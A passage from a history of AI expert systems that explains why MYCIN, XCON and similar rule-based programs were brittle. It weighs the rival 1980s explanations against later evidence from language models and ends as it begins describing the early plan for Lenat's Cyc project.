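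The surgery rule in the earlier MYCIN-style example has this problem. It is based on the fact that cutting into the bowel can release bacteria into the blood. A surgeon could use that fact the day before an operation to decide whether to give preventive antibiotics. The rule can't help with that decision, because it applies only after an operation and its conclusion is about bacteria already in the blood.

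A knowledge engineer could add a rule for the precaution and another for forecasting a hospital's infections, but nothing in the program would connect the three rules. If a new surgical technique greatly reduced the risk, someone would have to remember that all three depended on the old figure, then find and change each one.

MYCIN's rules led from findings to treatments, so it could not predict the effects of a treatment. A physician could not ask it "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" and a hospital could not ask it when the patient was likely to go home, even though both questions were about the same infections and drugs that MYCIN handled well.

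The knowledge in conventional software was also hard to use for anything but its original purpose. Bobrow and colleagues gave the example of a payroll program, which contains a good deal of knowledge about tax. An employee can't use it to find out how two more deductions would affect their tax unless someone recodes it. Expert systems were supposed to avoid this problem by keeping their knowledge in a separate knowledge base, but each rule still had its intended use built into it.

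### How thousands of rules affected one another

Unlike MYCIN, whose problems mostly appeared at the edge of its field, XCON had trouble in the middle of its own. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, gives about 750 rules for the version that arrived from Carnegie Mellon in 1980. The figure often given for the first release is 480, perhaps because some counts leave out rules that only controlled the order of work. There were about 1,000 rules when DEC's staff took over maintenance roughly a year later. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history, gives about 3,300 for November 1983, citing a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant of DEC and John McDermott. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200, and the University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System* gives 10,129 for September 1988.

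Some of this growth was a sign of success, because DEC kept giving XCON more to do. Bobrow and colleagues broke down the first 2,500 or so additional rules by purpose. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended the job, for example to the layout of cables and of racks on the floor. The remaining half refined what the program already did, and most of those refinements were major.

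Developers had to revise existing rules as well as add new ones. Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or around 60 a week. They found that the program performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

The Auckland notes give an English version of a rule that shows why. The rule puts a certain type of disk drive into a cabinet, and it has 14 conditions and 5 actions. Some of the conditions describe the drive, its controller and the cabinet, but six make sure the rule applies at the right moment. For example, one requires that the program has reached the step of mounting equipment in containers, and another requires that no drives on a different type of connection, the IDC bus, are still waiting for a place.

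Suppose DEC introduces a new drive for the IDC bus, and someone adds it to the parts database before anyone has written a rule to mount it. (This case is invented, but it follows from the conditions.) A customer orders the new drive along with an old one. No rule can place the new drive, so it stays on the waiting list. The rule for the old drive requires that no IDC drives are waiting, so it never applies, and the old drive isn't placed in the cabinet either unless another rule handles it. The old drive and its rule have not changed, so someone who checks that rule to explain the faulty diagram will not find an error.

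Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, traced this sort of difficulty to the use of production rules, which define what to do in each situation but don't set out an overall order of work. Such rules suit a job in which the order hardly matters. Configuring a computer has a definite order, so XCON's developers had to build it into the rules' conditions, using various tricks over the years. They also let some rules serve more than one situation. A developer who later wanted to change a rule could not be sure of its original purpose.

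DEC responded with a new rule language called RIME and began to rewrite XCON in it. RIME assigned rules to subtasks and provided standard methods for carrying out those subtasks. In one common method, the program proposed operations, eliminated the unsuitable ones, carried out one of the rest and reviewed the result. Templates limited the forms a rule could take. Developers could therefore see which subtask a rule belonged to and no longer had to invent tricks to make rules apply in the right order.

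RIME could make each update easier, but not less frequent, because DEC kept introducing new products. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year, and reports that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast. If-then rules made each update more work, but any program that configured these products would have needed frequent updates.

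### Counting the same evidence twice

Rules can also interfere with one another through their certainty factors. Shortliffe and Buchanan developed these for MYCIN in the mid-1970s, and they became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model*. The formula for combining two certainty factors, a + b(1 − a), does not account for how the two pieces of evidence are related.

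A certainty factor in MYCIN represents a change in belief. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman showed that there are many ways to express such changes in terms of probability, and that all of them require pieces of evidence that bear directly on a hypothesis to be *conditionally independent*. For a disease with two tests, this means that once we know whether a patient has the disease, one test result gives no information about the other.

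A small example shows what happens when this is false. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 500 have an infection. A test is positive for 400 of the 500 infected patients and for 100 of the 500 others. A positive result is thus four times as common among the infected, a *likelihood ratio* of 4. One of the possible ways to convert a likelihood ratio above 1 into a certainty factor is:

CF = 1 − 1/(likelihood ratio)

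This gives the test a certainty factor of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will also be positive for 320 (80%) of the 400 infected patients who tested positive on the first, and for 20 (20%) of the 100 uninfected patients who did. Two positive results are therefore 16 times as common among the infected, so the certainty factor should be 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375. MYCIN's formula gives the same value: 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.9375. Of the 340 patients with two positive results, 320 (94%) have the infection.

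Suppose instead that the second "test" is another technician's reading of the same slide, and that the two technicians always agree. The same 400 infected and 100 uninfected patients who were positive once are now positive twice, so the likelihood ratio is still 4 and the chance of infection is still 80%. But both rules in the knowledge base apply, so the program again arrives at 0.9375. One in five of these patients is uninfected, while 0.9375 would be appropriate if only one in 17 were. A third reading of the slide would raise the program's number to about 0.98.

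Real findings seldom overlap this completely, but they often overlap somewhat. Fever and a fast pulse, for example, tend to occur together whatever the cause. It is less clear how much harm this did in practice. MYCIN used certainty factors throughout and still matched Stanford's specialists in its 1979 test, so the errors cannot have ruined its choice of drugs on those cases.

The problem also undermines one of the main attractions of rules, that builders could add them one at a time. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, Heckerman and Horvitz distinguished two kinds of modularity. Rules are *syntactically* modular if a builder can add or delete one without editing the rest. They are *semantically* modular if each rule stays correct whatever other rules are present. They argued that rules for uncertain reasoning have the first property but rarely the second. In the example,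 the rule for the second technician's reading is accurate by itself, but adding it makes the program worse.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Expert systems were also limited by the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*, the slowness and cost of drawing knowledge out of experts and writing it down as rules. According to Bobrow and colleagues, DEC and its partners spent more than 50 person-years developing the prototype into XCON, while it grew from about 700 rules to about 3,500. That is roughly one additional rule per person per week, though the time also included testing, rewriting old rules and other programming.

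Experts could readily describe the usual cases, but they often remembered exceptions only when they saw the program get one wrong. KubeDojo describes how six experts checked XCON's output on 50 orders in late 1979, before DEC used it in manufacturing. Each order took one to two hours to examine. The developers then corrected the rules and ran the orders again. At Siemens, specialists supplied about 200 rules for SICONFEX, a program that configured operating systems. Neumann reports that its developers had to add many more rules of thumb, and that the finished program was equivalent to several thousand rules.

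Experts also differed in how they worked and what they knew. The oil services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements of the tilt of rock layers around a borehole. Its developers learned late in the project that the expert behind the original rules worked very differently from many others in the field. At Xerox, knowledge of how to design a copier's paper path was spread among many engineers. The team there wrote a document of more than 20 pages, with over 100 pages of appendices, before writing any code.

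Then the company had to keep the knowledge up to date. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. McCarthy, discussing why learning was so hard to program, said the available ways of changing programs "amount to education by brain surgery".

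All this limited what was worth building, but it did not set a fixed limit on what a program could do. If an expert can state a piece of knowledge and the rule language can express it, someone can add it to the program. XCON shows that a company with enough reason to pay for more rules could keep adding them past 10,000. The Illinois soybean program, which derived rules from examples, had also shown that not every rule had to come from interviewing an expert. When people said that a program "could not" handle certain cases, they sometimes meant that nobody was prepared to pay for the rules.

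The difference between too expensive and impossible matters little to a company when a task needs an enormous or unknown amount of knowledge. Bobrow and colleagues advised companies to choose tasks that take an expert an hour or two, because longer ones probably needed too much knowledge. They called tasks that depend mainly on common sense "a tar pit that should be avoided". Still, saying that a system is too expensive to build is a different claim from saying that it can't be built, because costs can fall.

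### What more rules could repair

Many of the failures that made expert systems look foolish would have been easy to fix. A rule that printed "replace lost fluids" whenever the organism was *Vibrio cholerae* would have let MYCIN give safe advice about cholera without a concept of death. Handling the stab wound would have taken one more rule, and handling *Legionella* would have taken an entry in the list of bacteria and some treatment rules. XCON improved largely through repairs like these.

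Repairs of this kind work well when similar cases keep coming and somebody reports the errors, as happened at DEC. Its staff sorted each reported problem by cause, such as a wrong component description or a missing rule, and assigned each type to a particular person. A rare disease may not appear often enough for anyone to notice the gap before a patient is harmed. The cholera rule also would not help with other diseases that kill before their drugs can work.

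Adding rules to MYCIN could have put its facts to a second use only by repeating them in a new form for each purpose. AT&T took a different approach with PROSE, its program for configuring telephone equipment. Wright and colleagues describe a type of shelf whose seven slots must hold both signal-processing cards and monitoring cards. PROSE records, as a fact about the shelf, that the number of signal cards is at most seven minus the number of monitoring cards. If a salesperson needs a shelf with two monitoring cards, the program can use this fact to plan for up to five signal cards. If a customer sends in a list with two monitoring cards and six signal cards, the program needs only the same fact to reject it. PROSE's language could not express "not", which helped keep its reasoning fast, but the team had no major problems describing AT&T's products in it.

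Extra rules tend to make double-counting worse, because each one adds evidence that may overlap with the evidence already counted. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommended recording the overlaps in a *belief network*, a representation grounded in probability theory. It is a diagram of findings and causes, with links showing which depend on which. Both readings of the slide would be linked to the slide itself, so the second reading would add nothing. Edward Shortliffe had been MYCIN's principal author, so the paper partly corrected his own earlier work. An expert can still supply the links and numbers by hand.

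These faults were therefore limits of production rules or of certainty factors, and other programs with hand-written knowledge could avoid them. Unforeseen cases were harder to handle. The most promising approach was to give a program the principles of its subject and let it work out the consequences. SOPHIE, a research program described by Bobrow and colleagues, could predict the correct behavior of many kinds of physical device. When a device's output differed from the prediction, SOPHIE used the same principles to suggest which part had failed, so it did not need a separate rule for every fault. But it reasoned in such small steps that Bobrow and colleagues considered programs of this type too slow for most practical work on 1986 computers. It also needed someone to write down the principles, which is much easier for a device that people designed than for a patient with cholera.

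## Rival explanations of brittleness and the evidence between them

One extra rule would have made MYCIN's advice on cholera safe, but the program needed many extra rules, and researchers of the 1980s offered several explanations why. Each explanation attributed brittleness to something that expert systems lacked, came with a proposal for supplying it, and implied that programs without it would stay brittle. More than one explanation could be right, since a program can lack several things at once, but they implied very different limits. A better formula might fix brittleness that came from the way MYCIN combined uncertain evidence, but it would not help if the cause was that the program had no body.

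### Everyday facts

McCarthy had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense, and he blamed its absence for brittleness. Much of this common sense was knowledge that people use without calculating. If a speaker knocks a glass of water off a lectern, everyone in the room knows that the glass will break and that the water won't splash ten feet. Physicists have equations for this, but nobody in the audience has the measurements they require, or the time to solve them before deciding whether to move away. Common sense also includes facts about people. McCarthy suggested that an advanced MYCIN might need to know that a patient won't take a nasty-tasting medicine unless convinced it is necessary.

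He proposed to fix this by writing such facts in mathematical logic, so that a program could use each one for many purposes. He devised circumscription because new facts can overturn everyday conclusions, which standard logic doesn't allow. For example, if you know that a friend has a car, you may decide to ask for a lift. You drop the idea when you hear the car is being repaired, and return to it when you hear it will be ready in half an hour.

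McCarthy's explanation implied a limit only for programs without common sense, and only on work that requires it. He pointed out that chess programs did well without it. He thought that progress on common sense would be difficult and that far too few people were working on it, but he gave no reason why a machine couldn't have it.

### Causes beneath the rules

MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug binds to growing teeth and can stain them permanently. A physician who knows this may still give tetracycline to a child who would otherwise die, since stained teeth are the lesser harm. MYCIN's rule did not include the reason behind it, so the program had no way to determine when an exception was justified. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, by William Clancey of Stanford, used this example to show that MYCIN's rules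 rested on models of disease that the program did not contain.

Randall Davis at MIT proposed giving programs the missing models. *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function* (Davis, Shrobe and colleagues, 1982) describes a way to find faults in digital circuits from how the parts connect and what each part does. In a small example circuit, the left, middle and right multipliers each receive a 2 and a 3, so each should produce 6. The left adder sums the outputs of the left and middle multipliers, and the right adder sums those of the middle and right ones. Both adders should show 12, but the left one shows 10.

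If the middle multiplier were broken and had produced 4, the right adder would also show 10, but it shows 12. So if only one part is broken, it must be the left multiplier or the left adder. Nobody had to write a rule for "10 instead of 12", and the same reasoning works on circuits that are new to the program. Davis reported tests of such a system on several circuits in *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior*.

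However, this method can also fail, because it assumes that signals travel only along the wires in the diagram. A splash of solder can join two wires that the diagram shows as separate. Davis and colleagues found that the method could not handle some well-known kinds of fault because its assumptions about what can go wrong were built in. They wanted programs to represent those assumptions explicitly and drop them when nothing else explained the symptoms. This helps a lot with solder faults, but someone still has to think of the assumptions.

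B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University was more cautious about causal models. Chandrasekaran and Mittal, in *Deep versus compiled knowledge approaches to diagnostic problem-solving* (first published in 1983), agreed that most expert systems were collections of "pattern → action" rules without deep understanding of their subject. But a program may not need that understanding if someone has already worked out its consequences and stored them. Chandrasekaran, Stickler and Smith (1987), in *Structure of Medical Knowledge and Deep Reasoning*, argued that a program needs causal reasoning when some of this stored, or "compiled", knowledge is missing. A program that has a list of tests for telling two diseases apart can look up the right one. Without the list, it has to work out what each disease would do to the body and find a test on which they differ. McDowell (1991), reviewing programs that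 reasoned from deep knowledge, noted that such reasoning can take a great deal of computing if it is unconstrained, and that the programs partly reduced this by adding other methods.

This explanation limited programs whose rules jump straight from findings to conclusions. A symbolic program with a good causal model would escape.

### Learning

John Holland of the University of Michigan thought expert systems were brittle because people had to do all the revising. His 1986 chapter *Escaping Brittleness* proposed that a program should keep using if-then rules but discover and test them itself. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) explain that Holland expected any adaptive system to face "perpetual novelty", so no rule set could be finished.

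Holland's design, called a *learning classifier system*, gives each rule a strength. When several rules fit the current situation, the stronger ones are more likely to act. A rule that earns a reward becomes stronger. It is harder to reward the rules that acted earlier and made the success possible. Holland's solution was the *bucket brigade*, in which each rule that acts passes part of its strength to the earlier rule that created the conditions for it to act.

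In an invented example, an opening rule and a finishing rule each start with a strength of 100. Each gives up a tenth of its strength whenever it acts, and the finishing rule receives a reward of 20. In the first round, the opening rule gives up 10 and gets 10 from the finishing rule, so it stays at 100. The finishing rule gives up 10, receives 20 and rises to 110. In the second round, the finishing rule passes back 11 and the opening rule rises to 101, so credit moves backward one step at a time. Meanwhile, a *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled on evolution, recombines parts of successful rules to make new ones for testing.

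Such a system could build up general rules with more specific exceptions. A general rule would still apply in an unfamiliar case, and the system could try new rules without disturbing what it already did well. Bull and Kovacs, in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, quote the 1986 promise by Holland and his co-authors of learning without the "brittleness" of most expert systems.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland, whose *Parallel Distributed Processing* also appeared in 1986, wanted to give up explicit rules as well. In the neural networks they studied, each piece of knowledge is spread over many connections, and each connection helps store many pieces. An incomplete input can therefore still produce a reasonable output, whereas a production rule does nothing when one of its conditions fails. They trained one network on 420 English verbs and their past tenses, then tested it on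 86 others. It formed many regular past tenses correctly without being given the rule "add -ed". But the linguists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out in 1988 that it also produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail", which suggests that a network could be brittle too.

Holland's explanation implied a limit on programs that cannot revise themselves, whether or not they use rules. Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation was wider and suggested that explicit symbols and rules were the wrong basis for modeling much of thought.

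McCarthy objected to both, arguing that a program must be able to represent something before it can learn it. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, for example, learned the best values for its numerical settings, but it could not learn strategies that did not correspond to any setting, however much it practiced. On this view, learning would have to wait for progress on representation. Neural network researchers were betting that a large enough network could develop its own representations.

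### Uncertain evidence

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) that a program could not safely handle uncertainty by applying rules one at a time. One of Pearl's examples starts with two sensible rules. If the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet. If the grass is wet, it probably rained. If the sprinkler was on, a program that chains these rules will conclude, absurdly, that it probably rained.

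In an invented example, it rains on 20 out of 100 nights and the sprinkler runs on 50, independently of the weather. The grass is dry only on the 40 nights with neither, so it is wet on 60. Someone who sees wet grass should raise the chance of rain from 20% to 20 in 60, or 33%. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, they should lower it back to 20%, because it rained on 10 of those 50 nights and the sprinkler would have wet the grass either way. The chained rules raise the belief in rain when they should lower it.

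Pearl's solution was the belief network, which would link both the rain and the sprinkler to the wet grass. If poor handling of uncertainty were the main cause of brittleness, the limit would apply to MYCIN-style certainty factors and similar schemes, not to symbolic programs in general.

Evidence against this explanation was already available. Doyle (1983) noted experiments in which changing the numbers on expert systems' rules had little effect on performance. If the numbers mattered so little, errors in them were unlikely to be the main reason the programs failed. Pearl's criticism still partly holds, because reducing a rule's strength from 0.6 to 0.5 does not test what happens when a chain of rules points the wrong way. But in the cholera case the list of possibilities was wrong, so better probabilities would still have left the patient without fluids.

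### Bodies

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, attributed brittleness to overly simple representations and said that broadening them had been "frustratingly difficult". In *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, Brooks (1988) also expressed doubts about neural networks and thought that intelligence probably had no single key.

In papers over the next few years, including *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks argued, more radically, that most of the job was turning the world into symbols, which expert systems left to people and instruments. MYCIN did not have to detect that a patient looked pale and thirsty, because it received only the answers to its questions. A robot with sensors could check the world directly instead of relying on somebody's description. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered around offices collecting empty drinks cans without keeping a map of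 the building.

This explanation applied to any program whose information about the world came only as ready-made symbols, including a neural network trained only on text. Unlike the others, it therefore implied a clear prediction about the language models of the 2020s.

### Why the failures could not settle it

Supporters of nearly all these explanations could see the cholera case as confirming their view, because the program lacked everyday knowledge about death, had no causal model of the disease, did not learn from its patients and never saw a patient. People who believed that no machine could equal human understanding could cite the case too.

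The mistake here is to take a failure that an explanation predicts as evidence for that explanation over its rivals. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why this does not work:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

This example compares the probabilities of four hypotheses about how far the limit extends, before and after an expert system fails badly on an unforeseen case. P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before this evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. The values of P(H) are only illustrative.

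| How far the limit extends | Before | Chance of the failure | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules only | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 41% |
| All symbolic AI | 20% | 90% | 0.18 | 27% |
| Any machine | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 14% |
| No limit, more rules would do | 40% | 30% | 0.12 | 18% |

The products add up to 0.66, which is P(E), and dividing each product by 0.66 gives the last column. The hypothesis of a limit on all machines has risen from 10% to 14%, so someone who suspected such a limit now has more reason to. But all of the added probability came from the "no limit" hypothesis, and the three limit hypotheses are still in their original ratio of 3:2:1.

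More failures of the same kind would not help distinguish the three explanations that posit a limit. If a thousand expert systems failed on a thousand unforeseen cases, the probability of "no limit" would fall almost to zero, and the probabilities of the other three would approach 50%, 33% and 17%. With these starting probabilities, no number of failed expert systems could make a limit on all machines more than 17% likely.

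The 30% is the most doubtful number in the table. Even if rules had no limit, MYCIN would very probably have failed on cholera, because nobody had put in the relevant knowledge. If that number is 90% instead, the failure doesn't change any of the probabilities.

Karp and Wilkins (1989), in *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems*, made much the same objection at the time. They examined the standard complaints about systems such as MYCIN, DENDRAL and R1, including that the systems failed abruptly, could not handle new problems and could not detect their own limits. Many people blamed these failings on "shallow" production rules. Karp and Wilkins found too little evidence for that link and concluded that the failings showed only a general lack of knowledge. They added that the early systems already used most of the supposedly deep methods.

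Hardly anyone ran experiments that could have decided between the rival explanations of brittleness. A good experiment would have compared two programs built from the same knowledge, one with the proposed repair and one without, on cases that neither builder had seen. As late as 1996, Tim Menzies complained in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* that the few experiments on knowledge acquisition were too poorly controlled to show which of the competing approaches worked.

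### Observations that could separate the explanations

An observation helps to choose between hypotheses when they disagree about how likely it is. For the explanations of the 1980s, the useful observations were mostly successes by programs that lacked the supposedly essential ingredient, or failures by programs that had it:

| Supposed cause of brittleness | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| No everyday facts written in logic | A program handles everyday cases although nobody wrote the facts down |
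| No explicit causal model | A program without one answers new questions about causes |
| No learning | A program that learns is just as brittle |
| Poor handling of uncertainty | A program with sound probabilities still fails just outside its field |
| No body or perception | A program that has only read text acquires broad knowledge of the world |

The same applies to the hypotheses about how far the limit extended. Suppose a neural network that learned from data answers a wide range of everyday questions correctly. Say this result has a 1% chance if no machine could do this, to allow for a misleading test, and a 50% chance under each of the other hypotheses. The probability of a limit on any machine then drops from 14%, in the last column of the earlier table, to about 0.3%. But the network's success does not help decide between a limit on hand-written rules and a limit on all symbolic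 AI, so the odds between them stay at 3 : 2. Separating those two would take a symbolic program of similar breadth.

### What later programs showed

Michalski and Chilausky had already compared the Illinois soybean program's learned rules with a specialist's rules on the same diseased plants. The specialist's rules gave the right disease about 72% of the time, and the learned rules about 97%. The British AI researcher Donald Michie cited this experiment when arguing that programs should extract rules from experts' example decisions. The approach was well established by the time Langley and Simon (1995), in *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction*, called building knowledge bases for expert systems an important use of machine learning.

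The soybean result is weak evidence about brittleness, because the learned rules still covered only soybean diseases. Shalizi, reviewing *Induction*, the 1986 book by Holland and others, was impressed by other rule-based programs that learned, including one that had in effect arrived at the wave theory of sound.

Holland's own system did less well. Bull and Kovacs report that it was hard to get working as intended, and interest faded. Other researchers applied versions of it to poker, gas pipelines and models of the stock market. According to Forrest and Mitchell, other methods of learning from reward are now more popular, although some of those methods' main ideas appeared earlier in the bucket brigade.

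Belief networks made it possible to test Pearl's explanation fairly. In the early 1990s, David Heckerman and colleagues compared two versions of Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. The first assumed that the findings were independent given the disease, and the second recorded how they depended on one another. On 53 cases, the first version's diagnoses received an average rating of about 8 out of 10, and the second's about 9. This is good evidence that dependence between findings matters, since the knowledge in both versions came from human expertise. But the second version could still diagnose only lymph node diseases, so sound probabilities improved the program's answers within its field without extending it to others.

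The evidence on breadth came from large language models. Their developers train them to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and nobody enters facts about cholera, sprinklers or glasses of water one by one. In 2011 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test of common sense using sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". A program has to work out what "it" refers to, and changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. By about 2020, language models answered over 90% of such questions correctly.

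They also learned a good deal about causes. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 pairs of related quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. GPT-4 answered correctly about 97% of the time using only the names. Earlier programs for this task looked for the answer in tables of measurements.

Everyday physics is harder for these models when they have to see it. Two studies from 2025 used a method that psychologists developed for infants, who look longer at events that surprise them. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, showed programs pairs of videos, one of a possible event and one of an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A program that had learned by predicting missing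 parts of ordinary videos could usually tell the two apart, and even a single week of training video was enough to do better than chance. Language models that could also process video did much worse, close to chance.

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) then made the scenes more complex and realistic in *IntPhys 2*. Most of the models they tested scored around 50%, which is what guessing would give, while people were nearly perfect. The results cover only models from mid-2025, but they show that a model can have read a great deal about objects and still miss an impossible event that people spot easily.

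### Where each explanation stands

The case for learning gained the most support, because programs acquired broad everyday knowledge once they could learn from data on a large enough scale. Rumelhart and McClelland's approach would suggest this result, though their own networks were far too small to show it. The result was hard to foresee. In his 1988 column, Brooks mocked a Stanford professor for predicting in 1962 that people would soon talk to neural networks in English instead of programming computers. In 2025, Brooks called the prediction "directionally right" but still thought it had been unwarranted, because fulfilling it took decades of research and over a billion times as many adjustable weights as the professor had planned.

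Part of Holland's argument arguably still stands. He wanted programs that would keep learning as the world changed, and Brooks points out that language models do not continually adapt. Developers mostly release a model with its weights fixed after training. The model can use new information that someone gives it, which MYCIN could do only in a very narrow sense, but this is not quite what Holland meant.

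McCarthy was right that expert systems lacked everyday knowledge and that many applications would need it, but he was wrong, or at least too pessimistic, to think that people would first have to work out how to represent it. His defenders reply that correct answers don't prove that a model has common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) accepts that language models beat Levesque's test but argues that the test was a poor measure of common sense. This is a reasonable objection to the test, but it is much less convincing as a defence of McCarthy's explanation, which implied that programs without hand-written everyday facts should have done badly on it.

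The view that programs need explicit causal models has a mixed record. Language models answer many questions about causes without anyone giving them such a model, so breadth did not require one. Pearl replies that they learn from text by people who already understand causes, so their success doesn't show that a program could discover causes from raw observations. He is right, and the distinction matters for science. But MYCIN's builders also gave it other people's knowledge, and language models were much better at absorbing such knowledge. Reasoning from the structure is still a good way to find a fault in a circuit with a reliable diagram.

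Pearl correctly identified a fault in how certainty factors handled uncertainty, and belief networks repaired it. But his explanation was too narrow to account for brittleness in general, because a program can calculate perfectly with the possibilities it has and still lack the relevant one.

Of the rival explanations, the claim that programs need a body has lost the most support. A program without a body or senses can learn from text what cholera does to a patient and how to treat it, which is the sort of knowledge MYCIN lacked. Brooks's defenders can answer that people with bodies wrote the text, and that reading about objects did not teach models to follow them in a video. The first answer explains where the knowledge came from, but a program can still acquire it second-hand. The second is stronger, but it supports only the smaller claim that physical understanding benefits from perception.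 The program that did best in the study by Garrido and colleagues had only watched videos and had never picked anything up.

None of this decides whether the old limit belonged to hand-written rules or to symbolic AI as a whole. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference panel at which Chandrasekaran warned that people were looking at a few working systems and assuming that "all it takes is more of the same", perhaps 30,000 rules on a faster machine. He was right that this did not follow from the successes, but the failures did not rule out that more knowledge would work. The only way to find out was to write down far more of it than anyone had tried.

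## Cyc and the attempt to remove brittleness with more knowledge

Douglas Lenat spent almost forty years finding out what happens when people keep adding knowledge to a program. In 1984 he left a professorship at Stanford for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and started a project to write down common sense by hand. He called it Cyc, from the middle of "encyclopedia". Lenat published in advance what he expected at each stage and what he would conclude if it didn't happen. Few forecasters of the period did this, so the early forecasts for Cyc are unusually easy to score.

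### Why more knowledge was supposed to help

Lenat and Feigenbaum set out the theory in the 1987 paper that contains the DENDRAL figures. Their *knowledge principle* holds that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of what it knows about that task. They drew a curve of performance against knowledge, with three thresholds. Below the first, a program knows too little even to state the problem. Between the first and the second, the "competence threshold", each new piece of knowledge helps more than the last, until the program is about as good as an ordinary practitioner. After that, new knowledge mostly covers rare cases, and the curve flattens towards the third threshold, the level of a complete expert. The estimate of 50 to 1,000 rules, which made automating the professions one job at a time seem feasible, was for the competence threshold. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that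 about as many rules again would take a program much of the way to the third.

This curve describes one task at a time, so it doesn't explain what happens just outside the task. To explain that, Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed the *breadth hypothesis*, that intelligent performance in unexpected situations often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing an analogy with a distant field. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, then experience of the same company's other products, and finally the knowledge that it sometimes helps to switch a device off and on or hit it. Each layer is weaker than the one above, but the engineer always has something to try, whereas an expert system has only the top layer. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

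They admitted that the evidence for breadth was thinner, and wrote that they would have called the idea the Breadth Principle if they had as much evidence for it as for the knowledge principle. They also proposed that intelligence needs no undiscovered reasoning methods, because strategies for reasoning are knowledge too. If that was right, it made sense to put most of the effort into writing knowledge down.

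### How general knowledge could repair a rule

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives an example of what broader knowledge would do for an expert system. A medical specialist enters the rule that if the doctor asks the patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has x. The rule looks fine to us because we know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program lacks that knowledge, so the rule might as well read "if F083 of A, B and C is D, conclude F002 of B and C". It will go wrong when patients lie, for example about insanity in the family. A knowledge engineer could add an exception, but would have to list every embarrassing subject and revise the list as customs changed.

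Cyc would instead prompt the specialist to say what sort of thing "asked in interview" is. The specialist points to "querying", which Cyc already stores as a kind of communicating. At this stage Cyc kept its knowledge in *frames*, records that each describe one concept in a set of labelled slots. The frame for communicating has a slot for the constraints that the listener must be able to understand the message and the speaker must want to convey it. The frame for remembering adds the constraint that the memory must be accurate.

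Cyc then breaks the interview into steps. The doctor asks, the patient remembers and answers, and the doctor remembers the answer. Cyc collects the constraints on each step and reverses them, which produces six ways for the rule to fail. The patient may not have understood the question, may not have wanted to give the true answer, or may have remembered wrongly. The doctor may have misunderstood the reply, misremembered it, or not wanted to ask the true question. Cyc can mark this last possibility as unlikely, because doctors provide a service to patients.

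This is a good answer to the objection that builders cannot write rules for cases they don't foresee. The medical specialist never thought about lying, but somebody had already written down what communication requires. However, the example uses only a handful of frames. Lenat and colleagues noted that Cyc could go on to deaf patients and background noise, and that the possibilities would gradually become less likely. With millions of statements, a program has many remote possibilities to consider. In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Ernest Davis, a New York University specialist in common-sense reasoning, observed that Cyc needs enough rules but must also avoid being distracted by the wrong ones, which is probably harder.

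### The plan and its tests

The 1985 plan began with about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Lions and tigers counted as the same type of article, but cheese and cheesemaking did not. For each article, the researchers would enter the facts it stated and then the facts its writer had assumed. To understand the three-sentence article on coke, the fuel, a reader has to know that using a fuel typically consumes it, and that people run industrial processes because the results are worth more than the ingredients.

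A larger staff would then add the rest of the encyclopedia by copying and editing existing entries. Someone entering Britannia metal, for instance, would copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differed. Lenat and colleagues also hoped that Cyc would do some of this editing itself by analogy. If it contained a rule about using infiltrators against an enemy and a statement that medicine resembles warfare, it could propose a medical version of the rule.

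They attached a measure to each goal and described what they would do if they missed it. These were the main ones:

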